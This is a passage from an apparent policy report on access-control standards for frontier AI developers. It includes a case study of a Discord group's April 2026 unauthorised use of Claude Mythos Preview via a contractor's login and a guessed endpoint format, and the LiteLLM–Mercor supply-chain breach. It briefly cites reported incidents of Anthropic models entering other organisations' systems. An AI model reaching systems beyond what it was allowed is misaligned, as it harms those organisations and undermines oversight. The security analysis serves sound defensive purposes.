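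The most detailed text so far is an outline that NIST (2026) released for a workshop in January. It covers predictive AI, such as software that forecasts when machines will need repair or screens job applicants. Several of its controls would also suit a frontier developer:

- Under least privilege, the limits apply to software services and AI agents as well as people. Automated systems such as training pipelines have their own unshared identities, and each service account can reach only particular datasets, model files and machines.
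- Under exfiltration, the organisation guards against people extracting details of the model or its training data by using it, as well as against the copying of files.
- Under supply chain, the organisation tracks where components came from and checks that they are authentic.

The supply-chain controls cover components but not a supplier's workers. For workers, the outline relies on the catalogue's "moderate" controls, which it assumes the organisation already follows. One of these requires outside providers to tell the organisation when a worker with credentials leaves or changes jobs, which would help a developer that uses a labelling firm.

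NIST uses "moderate" for systems whose failure would cause serious harm and "high" for those whose failure would cause severe or catastrophic harm. The weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon seem to belong in the high category. NIST has said it will revisit the assumption.

NIST (2025) also planned an overlay for AI developers, which would link the catalogue to NIST's guidance on secure software development and on the misuse of powerful models. It aimed to publish the first drafts in the series by the end of June 2026 and to finish in 2027. In early December 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* page still listed nothing newer than the January outline. NIST had renamed the project in October because a presidential order required agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

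NIST's second project adapts its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The framework lists outcomes that a security programme should achieve. The December 2025 draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), ranks these outcomes from 1, the most urgent, to 3. For securing AI systems, it gives a 1 to least privilege and to monitoring suppliers throughout the relationship, a 2 to security terms in supplier contracts, and a 3 to arrangements for after a contract ends. The last ranking is questionable, since leaving a former contractor's key active is one of the simplest ways to lose control of access.

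The draft's advice on supplier contracts is mostly that "standard cybersecurity practices apply". Megas and colleagues explain that AI systems have a larger supply chain than most software, but that organisations can set requirements for suppliers in the same way. The draft doesn't include contract terms specific to unreleased models.

NIST held three working sessions on the profile in April and May 2026. It was still reviewing comments in mid-November, according to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page. KPMG (2026), a consultancy, suggested that regulators might use the profile as a benchmark of diligence even though it is voluntary. After a leak, for example, a regulator could ask why a developer had ignored a widely accepted recommendation. That argument will be stronger once NIST finalizes the profile.

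### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The British government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. Its 13 principles cover the stages from design to the disposal of old models and data. The code is voluntary, but it distinguishes requirements ("shall") from recommendations ("should").

The code requires ("shall") a developer to carry out due diligence on an external provider, such as a labelling firm, but only recommends ("should") that the developer ensure the provider follows the code too. A developer that gives customers or collaborators access through an endpoint must also protect the endpoint against attack, for instance by limiting how fast anyone can query it. Like RAND's similar limit, a query limit would do little against someone using a borrowed login.

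The government intended the code to become an international standard and took it to ETSI, a European standards body. ETSI published a technical specification based on it in April 2025, then a full European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026. The principles remained largely the same. EN 304 223 was not a harmonised standard under the AI Act when ETSI published it, so following it did not give a provider the Act's presumption of compliance. A customer anywhere can still require it by contract.

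### What ISO standards require and auditors check

Companies more often show their customers ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports. ISO/IEC 27001, last revised in 2022, is a standard for managing information security. An organisation decides which parts of its business its security management system covers, assesses the risks, and chooses controls from the standard's annex, which lists 93, or from elsewhere. It must justify leaving out any control in the annex. Controls in the annex include agreeing security requirements with each supplier, monitoring suppliers' practices, and reviewing and removing access rights.

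ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies the same approach to the responsible development and use of AI. One control covers the division of responsibilities between an organisation and its suppliers, partners and customers. Another calls for a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the organisation's approach to responsible AI. Neither standard specifies how many contractors may have access to a model.

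SOC 2 is an audit report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It always covers security and can also cover confidentiality, privacy and other subjects. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually three months to a year.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | ISO/IEC 27001 or 42001 certificate |
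|---|---|---|
| What it attests | The controls the company described were suitably designed and worked during the period | The company runs a management system that meets the standard |
| Who writes it | The company describes its system; an independent accounting firm tests the controls and gives an opinion | A certification body, after its own audit |
| What the auditor samples | Records such as approvals for new accounts and the closing of old ones | Documents, interviews and records from selected teams and sites |
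| What a customer sees | A confidential report listing the tests and any failures | A short certificate stating the scope; the audit report usually stays with the company |
| How long it lasts | It covers a past period | Three years, with yearly check-ups |

Sampling can miss rare failures. Suppose 1% of a company's former contractors still have working accounts, and an auditor checks 25 former contractors at random. The chance that the auditor finds none of the working accounts is about

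0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

or 78%. An auditor who compares the full list of accounts with the full list of leavers would do better, and software makes this fairly easy. But one working account may be enough for an intruder.

Even a complete check of accounts might not cover a restricted model, because the company defines the system under audit. A report on its commercial service may leave out the research machines that run unreleased models. SOC 2 also lets a company exclude the controls that its suppliers operate, if it discloses this. The auditor usually tests whether the company followed its own rules, so if those rules let a thousand labellers query a dangerous model and a manager approved each account, the auditor may have no failure to report.

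Anthropic announced an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025, and people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor in April 2026. The certificate was not a guarantee that contractors wouldn't share their access, so the leak doesn't prove that it was wrong. Customers also have to trust the auditor, which became a problem in 2026 during a dispute over certificates held by LiteLLM, a software supplier. A customer worried about one model would learn more than the certificate shows by asking which systems the audit covered, which suppliers it excluded and who currently has access to that model.

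### What federal agencies require of AI suppliers

Government purchasing can make voluntary guidance mandatory without a new law. *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management* (Schoemaker, 2024) drew lessons for AI from the purchasing rules the US government already used for cybersecurity.

The Defense Department's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025) started as guidance, but an instruction in force since 8 September 2026 made its security requirements binding for some AI tools. The department's units may use AI tools to develop proprietary software only if the tools were built to those requirements and the department has formally approved them. The supplier must also let designated authorities audit and monitor the tool's use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

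For civilian purchasing, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, introduced a contract clause on 19 October 2026. It applies when an agency buys a product with a language model as a material feature and government data goes into or comes out of the model. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that contractors must make their best efforts to check the subcontractors involved and pass relevant duties on to those that handle government data. Contractors must report a security incident that may affect that data within 72 hours of discovering it, then send daily updates until they resolve it.

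This clause flows down to subcontractors, which the state laws leave out, and sets a short deadline. But it protects the government's data, not access to the model. If an unauthorized person used a contractor's login to query a restricted model without accessing government data, the incident duty probably wouldn't apply.

The checks on subcontractors may also be light. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), contractors can show they made these checks by collecting subcontractors' own attestations, audit reports or certificates. A weakly scoped certificate could therefore satisfy a federal requirement.

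GSA's March 2026 draft would have banned AI components made, developed or controlled by non-US entities. The June draft replaced the ban with four supply-chain roles, each with its own clause. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the final version narrowed the scope and restructured the flow-down rules. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, had called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models. That objection has some force because a developer that lets anyone download its model may have no contract with the firm that sells it to the government.

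### The defence act's AI security framework

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, the annual defence policy bill, became law on 18 December 2025. Section 1513 orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI that the department acquires, and to amend the department's purchasing rules to make the framework binding on contractors. The section covers model weights, source code, training data and development methods (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). The strictest requirements must give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the government systems that handle intelligence and military operations.

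The framework must cover the risk of theft, the supply chain and incident reporting procedures, but the law leaves the details to the department. It sets no reporting deadline and doesn't define an incident. Its examples of supply chain risks are counterfeit parts and "data poisoning", in which an attacker corrupts the data used to train a model. Its wording on insiders refers to the risk posed "to and by the workforce of the Department of Defense" and does not name the developers' employees or contractors. The department could still include them, because the framework must cover "all relevant aspects" of security.

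The binding rules apply to organisations that have an agreement with the department to develop, deploy, store or host AI. A labelling firm hired by the developer would normally have no such agreement, so the department would need a flow-down clause requiring the developer to apply the rules to its subcontractors. The law also covers only AI that the department acquires. A restricted model could therefore remain outside the framework because the developer does not sell it to the military or because the department excludes the developer. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the Pentagon left Anthropic out of agreements it announced with eight companies in May 2026, during a dispute over military use of Claude.

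Section 1512, a companion provision, concerns the department's own policy. *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation Apollo Research, explains that the policy must address data leaks, tampering and attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and must set standards for testing and auditing.

The department had to update Congress on section 1513 by 16 June 2026, but the law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the department took years to complete its existing certification scheme for contractors, which the framework is supposed to extend. The department does not appear to have published the AI framework yet, so developers have no new duties under section 1513 that outsiders can check.

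Some members of Congress want more specific rules. Jackson's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed voluntary guidance in June 2026 to help AI contractors reduce insider threats. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand went further with S. 5601, introduced on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA, the bill covers companies that have Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million and either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that has.

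These companies would have to report how they vet staff, control access and secure their supply chains, and recertify the information at least every 90 days. They would also have to report known or suspected incidents that materially affect a model's security, including unauthorised access, with a 72-hour deadline if there is an acute risk to national security. The bill would therefore cover some incidents involving borrowed logins that the state laws miss, even if nobody is hurt. It was still a proposal when it went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

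### Whether frontier models need their own standard

There is a good case for using general standards to control contractors' access. A worker who shares a login, or a former contractor whose key still works, poses the same problem at an AI developer as at a bank. Security staff already know the controls, and many auditors can test them. Megas and colleagues reflect this view by repeatedly referring readers to standard practices. A new standard would also take time, and NIST's own drafts show that this work can be slow.

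The main arguments for a separate standard concern who might attack a developer and who would be harmed. ISO/IEC 27001 lets an organisation decide which risks it will accept. Much of the harm from a stolen frontier model would fall on other people, so a developer could accept a risk that is reasonable for itself but bad for the public. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to assess an AI system's effects on people and society, but it doesn't set a required level of security based on the result. RAND's security levels and the EU's Code of Practice avoid this problem by specifying the kinds of attackers a developer must withstand.

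General standards also omit some safeguards specific to AI models, such as limits on how fast weights can leave a system and special rules for helpful-only versions. A bill from senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the National Security Agency identify weaknesses in advanced AI and issue guidance on preventing foreign theft, sabotage and espionage, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. The agency knows more about foreign attackers than most auditors, though it might have to keep some of its reasoning secret.

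Section 1513 combines the two approaches by requiring the department to build on NIST's catalogue and, where feasible, to design any extra requirements for all of its software, with additional parts for highly capable AI. This seems sensible. Ordinary controls could prevent many leaks through contractors if developers applied them to every supplier and someone checked that they did. Protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service needs stricter measures, and the department must weigh the security they provide against their drawbacks, including any slowing of AI development.

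## The April 2026 access to Claude Mythos Preview through a contractor

In April 2026 a small group used Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, without permission. According to press reports, they used one member's contractor access and a good guess about where the model was. Nobody is known to have stolen weights or hurt anyone, so the case fell outside most of the disclosure rules then in force.

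### The restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. It warned that the model might be used for cyberattacks if software makers couldn't first test it against their own products, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). It therefore gave the model only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of trusted partners that included Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco, to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software that many others depend on. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Anthropic gave the partners $100 million in usage credits.

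Some evidence supported the warning. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla said it had found and patched 271 flaws in its Firefox browser with the model's help.

Accounts differ on how many organisations had access. AFP's report in Citizen Digital, *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to Mythos AI model* (2026), gives 40 firms, and Platformer gives more than 40. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) lists eight named companies and about 40 other organisations, for a total of nearly 50. None of these figures includes the vendors that help Anthropic develop its models, and the reported unauthorised access came through one of them.

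Anthropic had two earlier lapses that exposed information but did not give anyone use of Mythos. Before the launch, Fortune revealed that the model existed after finding details in a database that Anthropic had left open to the public. A few weeks before Bloomberg's report, Anthropic also accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, according to Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access to Anthropic’s Supposedly-Super-Dangerous Claude* (2026).

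### Two weeks of unauthorised use

The group met in a private Discord channel, where members searched for information about unreleased AI models. They reportedly gained access to Mythos on the day of the announcement and used it regularly from then on.

The public learned of the access on 21 April from Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documentation and one person familiar with the matter, who asked not to be named for fear of reprisal. That person supplied screenshots and demonstrated the model live. Quiroz-Gutierrez understood the report to mean that the group still had access when the story appeared.

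Anthropic told AFP the same day that it was "investigating a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through a vendor's environment. It told CBS News that it had so far detected no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

In Anthropic's statement, "its own systems" apparently excludes whatever the company had made available to the vendor, because if the group did query Mythos, it reached a machine running the model. The statement also left open whether the access had happened. Futurism went further and reported that Anthropic had found no evidence of unauthorised access to Mythos, but it may have misread the statement, since the other outlets limit the denial to activity beyond the vendor.

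### How the group reportedly got in

The longest public extract from Bloomberg's report, in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, describes two things that made the access possible. The first was that one person had permission to use Anthropic's models and some related software, because they had done contract work evaluating the models for another company. Bloomberg withheld that company's name for security reasons.

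The group also relied on knowing how Anthropic labels the online locations of its models. The source said a data breach at Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI developers with training data, had revealed the format. The group used the format to make an educated guess about where Mythos was.

The contractor's permission mattered more than the endpoint's address. An address is hard to keep secret because every legitimate user has to know it or use software that contains it. A well-designed system refuses a stranger who has the right address, and it also refuses a known contractor who requests a model outside their assignment. If Bloomberg's account is correct, the contractor's permission worked for a model outside the contractor's assignment. Anthropic or its vendor would then have identified a real worker but failed to apply least privilege.

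Other explanations are possible. The vendor may have needed Mythos for its own evaluations, in which case the contractor may have had valid access and shared it with people who didn't. That would be closer to the borrowed login discussed earlier. Public accounts don't settle which happened, and they disagree on details:

- Gizmodo identifies Bloomberg's anonymous source as the contractor. Bloomberg's wording supports this, since it describes the access as something "the person" had.
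- Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* has the worker opening the model to "colleagues", while Bloomberg describes members of an online forum.
- A specialist quoted by Underhill (2026), in *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*, thought the users had got in by "just changing a model name". That fits the guess about location if the name formed part of the address.
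- The Decoder calls the information from Mercor publicly available. If so, far more people than this group could have made the same guess, though they would still have needed a login.

### From LiteLLM to Mercor

Mercor recruits specialists to write and grade material for AI training. It holds personal information about these workers and handles data belonging to AI developers.

The breach began in LiteLLM, a free software package that lets a program send requests to many companies' language models through one interface. Machines that run LiteLLM often store credentials for several services, which makes the package an attractive target. In late March 2026, attackers published altered versions on the public site where programmers get such packages. These versions collected credentials from the machines that installed them.

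According to Tom's Hardware, a group called TeamPCP attacked LiteLLM, and another group, Lapsus$, used the compromise to get into Mercor, which it had deliberately targeted. The thieves allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including the profiles of Mercor's recruits. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, and people whose information had leaked filed several class actions.

Tom's Hardware, crediting TechCrunch, extends the chain to a start-up called Delve. Delve sold software and services that helped companies obtain security certificates, and LiteLLM's maker had used Delve to obtain its own. In March an anonymous critic accused Delve of giving customers fabricated evidence of compliance. Delve denied the accusation. LiteLLM's maker then announced that it would have its certification redone through a competitor.

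LiteLLM's developers believed that the attackers had come in through Trivy, a security scanner that they ran when building the software and that TeamPCP had compromised earlier. Tom's Hardware reports that LiteLLM was "allegedly breached because of" Delve's fake credentials, but that claim goes too far, because a false certificate doesn't let anyone alter a software package. At most, the alleged fakery meant that nobody had properly checked the controls that might have limited the damage. Even a genuine audit could have missed the weakness.

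Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM compromise had affected it, but the evidence that Mercor's data helped anyone find Mythos is weaker, since that claim comes from Bloomberg's source. Whatever its role, the Mercor breach was public knowledge before 7 April. Hart argues in *Anthropic's Mythos breach was humiliating* that Anthropic could have expected people to use the leaked information against it. Anthropic could have changed the format before launching a model it considered dangerous, although tighter limits on contractors' accounts would have been better protection.

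### What the evidence supports

The table separates what different people were in a position to know.

| Claim | What it rests on | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic restricted Mythos on 7 April | Its own public announcement | Undisputed |
| People without permission used Mythos | Anonymous source, with screenshots and a live demonstration | Strong, though Anthropic confirmed only an investigation |
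| They started on 7 April | Anonymous source | Plausible; Anthropic's logs could settle it |
| A contractor's access let them in | Anonymous source; Anthropic's reference to a vendor environment fits | Fairly strong |
| Mercor's data revealed the format | Anonymous source | Moderate |
| The group avoided cybersecurity tasks | Anonymous source | Weak, because the source had reason to play down the harm |
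| The group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models | Anonymous source | Uncertain |
| The access stayed within the vendor's environment | Anthropic's statement, made early in its investigation | Provisional |
| Foreign governments have got in too | Conjecture by a security executive | No public evidence |

A live demonstration can show that someone had access to the model that day, but not what the group had asked it during the previous two weeks. The source said members preferred harmless tasks, such as building simple websites, partly to avoid detection. That motive is believable, but it also means the group knew it was doing something Anthropic would stop.

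Anthropic is best able to check. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher quoted by Hart, pointed out that the company can log and track how people use its models. Two weeks of queries from one vendor's accounts should be few enough to review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company later searched about 481 million transcripts in connection with a separate set of incidents.

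Anthropic does not appear to have published the results of its investigation into the Mythos access. That September assessment and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, cover cases where its models got into other organisations' systems. So the public still doesn't know whether the contractor acted alone, how many people used the model, when the access ended, or whether Anthropic changed its vendors' permissions.

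### Whether any rule required disclosure

Anthropic commented after a journalist had found the story, and no law clearly required it to comment at all. The answers below assume the press accounts are broadly correct.

| Rule | Reportable in April 2026? | Reason | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably not as a serious incident | No known theft of weights, attack or injury | What the group really did, and whether the AI Act covered Mythos |
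| California's SB 53 | Almost certainly not | Nobody is known to have reached the weights, died or been injured | How widely a court would read "access" to weights |
| New York and Illinois laws | No | They take effect in January 2027 | New York's new office could add reporting duties |
| US securities rules | No | Anthropic was a private company | Whether investors would consider a similar incident material after a listing |
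| US critical-infrastructure rules | No general duty | The general reporting rule was not yet final | Whether the final rule will cover a developer and this kind of access |
| Data-breach laws | Not for use of the model | Mythos is not personal information | Whether the vendor's environment also held people's data |

#### The European Union

Anthropic had signed the Code, but it was unclear whether the AI Act applied to Mythos. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, published by the law firm CMS and written before the leak became public, suggests that Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. One could counter that the partners were using Mythos to repair real products. Under the Act, supplying a model for use in the EU in the course of business can count as putting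 it on the market even if the supplier charges nothing. Much would therefore depend on whether any partner used Mythos in the EU.

If the Act did apply, building websites through someone else's login would more likely count as a near miss than as a serious incident. Anthropic had restricted Mythos because it considered general release too dangerous, so its argument that the risks were acceptable depended on the restriction working. The failure of that restriction gave Anthropic good reason to update its safety report. It may have done so without announcing it, since these reports can stay confidential. The Commission could not enforce these duties until August.

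#### The states

SB 53 was already in force, but the group used an endpoint and is not known to have accessed the weights or hurt anyone. A similar case in 2027 would probably lead to the same legal conclusion in all three states.

New York's original 2025 bill would have made this question harder to decide, because it covered unauthorised use that showed an increased risk of critical harm. Anthropic could have argued that a few enthusiasts making websites did not increase that risk. The state could have replied that anyone else with a similar login could have used the same route. The state's argument seems stronger, because the weakness in the system existed regardless of who used it.

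#### Securities law

The Securities and Exchange Commission's definition of a cybersecurity incident for listed companies covers unauthorised events on information systems that the company owns or uses, so a company can't ignore an incident merely because it happened at a supplier. The four-day deadline starts once the company judges the incident material, which roughly means a reasonable investor would consider it important.

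Anthropic and OpenAI were still private in April, but in June it was announced that both had confidentially filed for stock-market listings. A confidential draft doesn't trigger the four-day rule, which applies only once a company is subject to regular public reporting. Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its material risks. If a leak through a vendor had already happened, a prospectus that presented such a leak as hypothetical could mislead investors. Private companies are also liable for fraud when they sell shares, but that liability doesn't create a general duty to announce a security failure.

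Even after a listing, a company would have to report an incident only if it was material to investors. Two weeks of unauthorised website-building might matter little to a company's finances, but investors could still care if its sales depended on customers trusting it with restricted models, as Anthropic's partly do. Because the rule protects investors, a company that expected no significant loss might not have to report an incident that endangered the public.

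#### Critical infrastructure

In 2022, Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which requires the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to write a rule making certain organisations report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 but had not finalised it when the group gained access to Mythos.

The proposal would have come closer to covering this case than the AI laws do. It covers unauthorised access to an organisation's systems, or to non-public information in them, through a supply-chain compromise, and it does not require injury. The breach at Mercor might count as such a compromise, though a contractor who shared legitimate access would fit the wording less well. Anthropic would also have to be a covered organisation. The proposal generally covers companies above a certain size in critical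 sectors, including information technology, so a large AI developer might qualify.

Existing sector-specific rules would not have helped. American banks, for example, must report serious computer incidents to their regulator within 36 hours. JPMorgan Chase was a Glasswing partner, but the reported access went through Anthropic's vendor, and there is no sign that it disrupted the bank.

#### Personal data, and OpenAI's earlier vendor leak

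Every US state requires companies to notify people when certain personal information about them leaks, typically a name together with something a thief could exploit, such as a Social Security number. EU law defines personal data much more broadly and gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A model's address format may be useful to an intruder, but it is not personal information under either system.

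Mercor had clearer notification duties than Anthropic because its breach exposed information about its recruits. But notifying those recruits would not have warned anyone about restricted models.

These laws handle incidents like the one that affected OpenAI in November 2025 well. An attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which OpenAI used to analyse traffic on its website for developers. The data included some users' names, email addresses and approximate locations, but no passwords, keys or conversations. Mixpanel detected the intrusion around 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI told the public the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

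Many US states do not require notification when a breach exposes only names and email addresses without passwords, so OpenAI may have disclosed more than American law required. Most of the delay occurred at the vendor. Data-breach laws do cover vendors. California, for instance, requires a company that holds personal data it does not own to tell the owner immediately after discovering a breach. The state AI laws place no such duty on a contractor whose access to a frontier model is compromised.

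#### Why a duty would not have brought the news sooner

If Anthropic learned of the access on 21 April and all of these rules had applied, a 72-hour report would have been due on 24 April, a five-day report to the EU on 26 April, and a 15-day report to California on 6 May. Bloomberg had already published by these dates. The deadlines would probably not have started earlier, because Hart reports that a journalist, not Anthropic, uncovered the access. There is no public evidence that Anthropic noticed something earlier and kept quiet, though it may have.

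A reporting duty would have been more useful afterwards. It could have required Anthropic to tell an authority how the access worked, when it ended and which other models the group had used. Other developers that share vendors with Anthropic could have used that information, if the authority had been allowed to pass it on.

If the group had used Mythos to break into a company, the EU Code would have required Anthropic to report it. Under the American rules, the main duty would usually have fallen on the victim, which would have had to tell investors if it was publicly traded and customers if their personal data leaked. The victim might never have learned which model the attacker used, so it might not have mentioned Mythos in its report.

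### Was a leak inevitable?

David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen". He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access, and thought that each person added made a leak more likely.

At the hypothetical leak rate of 0.1% per person used earlier, 3,000 people would have about a 95% chance of at least one leak, which supports Lindner's argument. But he was describing employees of the partners, and the reported route ran through a contractor who evaluated models. Anthropic could have cut the Glasswing list in half without closing that route, so the number of partners doesn't explain this leak, though it may explain why some leak was likely.

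Olejnik's view leads to a different conclusion, that a company can prepare for this kind of failure. He called the failure "entirely imaginable" and said that the security industry had dealt with its kind for 20 years. IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), from a firm that advises security teams, likewise describes the techniques as ordinary and the risk from vendors and contractors as persistent. The two views are compatible if "inevitable" means that some contractor will eventually misuse access. That would not make it inevitable that the contractor could reach Anthropic's most dangerous model, or that the use would last two weeks.

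Ram Varadarajan, who runs the security company Acalvio, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are "a policy, not an architecture", and that policies fail. This is a fair criticism of restrictions that exist mainly in contracts and lists of approved names, but less so of access controls in general, since software can block a request whatever the worker intends. Tim Mackey of Black Duck Software, another security company, put some of the blame on Anthropic's description of Mythos, which he thought had challenged hackers to seek access. He may be right, but this group already collected information about unreleased models and might have looked for Mythos anyway.

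### How much harm was done

The argument that the access did little harm rests on the source's claim that the group wanted to play with new models and used Mythos for simple tasks. Nobody has publicly linked the group to an attack. Pia Hüsch, of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, told Hart that the lack of serious consequences seemed "a bit lucky". She also thought the case showed that many people could do the same without much technical skill, including some with far more money and worse intentions.

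Lindner said that if a random Discord group had got in, China already had too. Daring Fireball similarly asked why anyone should assume that Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian intelligence agencies had not. The suspicion is reasonable, because RAND's examples include spies who reach their targets through suppliers. But the group's success is evidence of a weakness that anyone else would still have had to find and use, and the group had the advantage of a member who already had a login.

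A model can be dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker and still do no damage during two weeks with hobbyists. The lack of damage doesn't rule out poor security at Anthropic, and it is weak evidence of what the next group would do. Daring Fireball also overlooks this when it argues that either Mythos is as dangerous as Anthropic says and the access was a colossal failure, or the access was unimportant and Anthropic exaggerated the danger. Sam Altman made the charge of exaggeration the same week, calling Anthropic's promotion "fear-based marketing", though as chief executive of OpenAI he runs its main competitor.

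### How governments reacted

Before the access became public, federal officials, leaders of the International Monetary Fund and others had already raised concerns about Mythos falling into the wrong hands, CBS News reports. The OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Surround Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026) describes authorities in the United States, Europe and Australia as stepping up oversight after the leak. That entry is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary, which doesn't represent the OECD's official view. It also doesn't separate concern about the leak from concern about the model's abilities.

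No regulator appears to have announced a penalty or published findings on the access. In Washington, much of the attention went to which agencies could use Mythos. SiliconANGLE reports that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had it, and that the Treasury wanted it. At the time, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk. CISA, which would receive reports under the infrastructure rule, apparently still had no access, and Tech Brew (2026) noted that the Discord group had got the model first.

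## The US government's control over who may use a model, June to October 2026

On 2 June 2026, six weeks after the public learned that outsiders had used Mythos Preview, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It invites developers to let the government test their most capable models and help choose who gets early access. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to bar foreigners from two new Anthropic models, and Anthropic turned both models off for every customer. Neither the order nor the ban requires a developer to limit what its contractors can access.

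### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order applies to "covered frontier models". According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, using a classified process that measures their "advanced cyber capabilities". Because the threshold is also classified, a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies, whereas under President Biden's 2023 order it could work out whether it had to report from a published number of computing operations. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping people make biological weapons would apparently not qualify.

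The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model under development qualifies
- give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access

Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an earlier draft of the order had a 90-day window and one unsigned version would have made the review mandatory. The legal journal Just Security points out that the order doesn't specify what the government should do with the 30 days, though press reports suggest officials would look for weaknesses to fix before release.

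If the framework had existed in the spring and Anthropic had joined it, the government could have received Mythos Preview on 8 March, 30 days before the launch, and had a say in who the Glasswing partners were. That probably wouldn't have prevented the April access, because the contractor involved reportedly worked for a firm that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the order gives the government no role in choosing such firms.

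The order may also increase the number of people with access. It directs CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate". Many of these organisations have small security teams and depend on outside firms for their computing, so a developer that serves them is also exposed to those firms' security weaknesses.

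The order subjects the government's own access to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. This is sensible because officials who test an unreleased model are another group of outsiders who could leak it. The order doesn't define "appropriate", and it sets no similar condition for trusted partners or the developer's contractors.

Section 3, which contains the provisions on covered models, government access and the choice of trusted partners, ends with a disclaimer that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The disclaimer applies only to that section and doesn't remove agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department relied on one of those powers ten days later.

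Another section directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. It doesn't mention people who get into a computer system to use an AI model, although prosecutors might be able to charge them under the same computer-crime law.

### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official said the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day officials presented the text to invited companies, but they did not let anyone scan or photograph it and said they would not publish it. Public knowledge of the framework therefore comes mostly from what attendees remember.

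Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering including them later. Several officials, rather than a single office, would review each model. The White House encouraged companies to submit versions close to release.

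The framework includes some access controls. During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, fewer employees could use it, and detailed logs would record who did. The press accounts don't specify whether the limit applies to the developer's employees, the government's or both. These precautions would be useful, but they would last a month at most, near the end of a model's development. Data labellers and contract evaluators often work on a model well before then.

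In September, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the final text had no process for companies to publicly report incidents that advanced models cause before release. One source described the definition of a covered model as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

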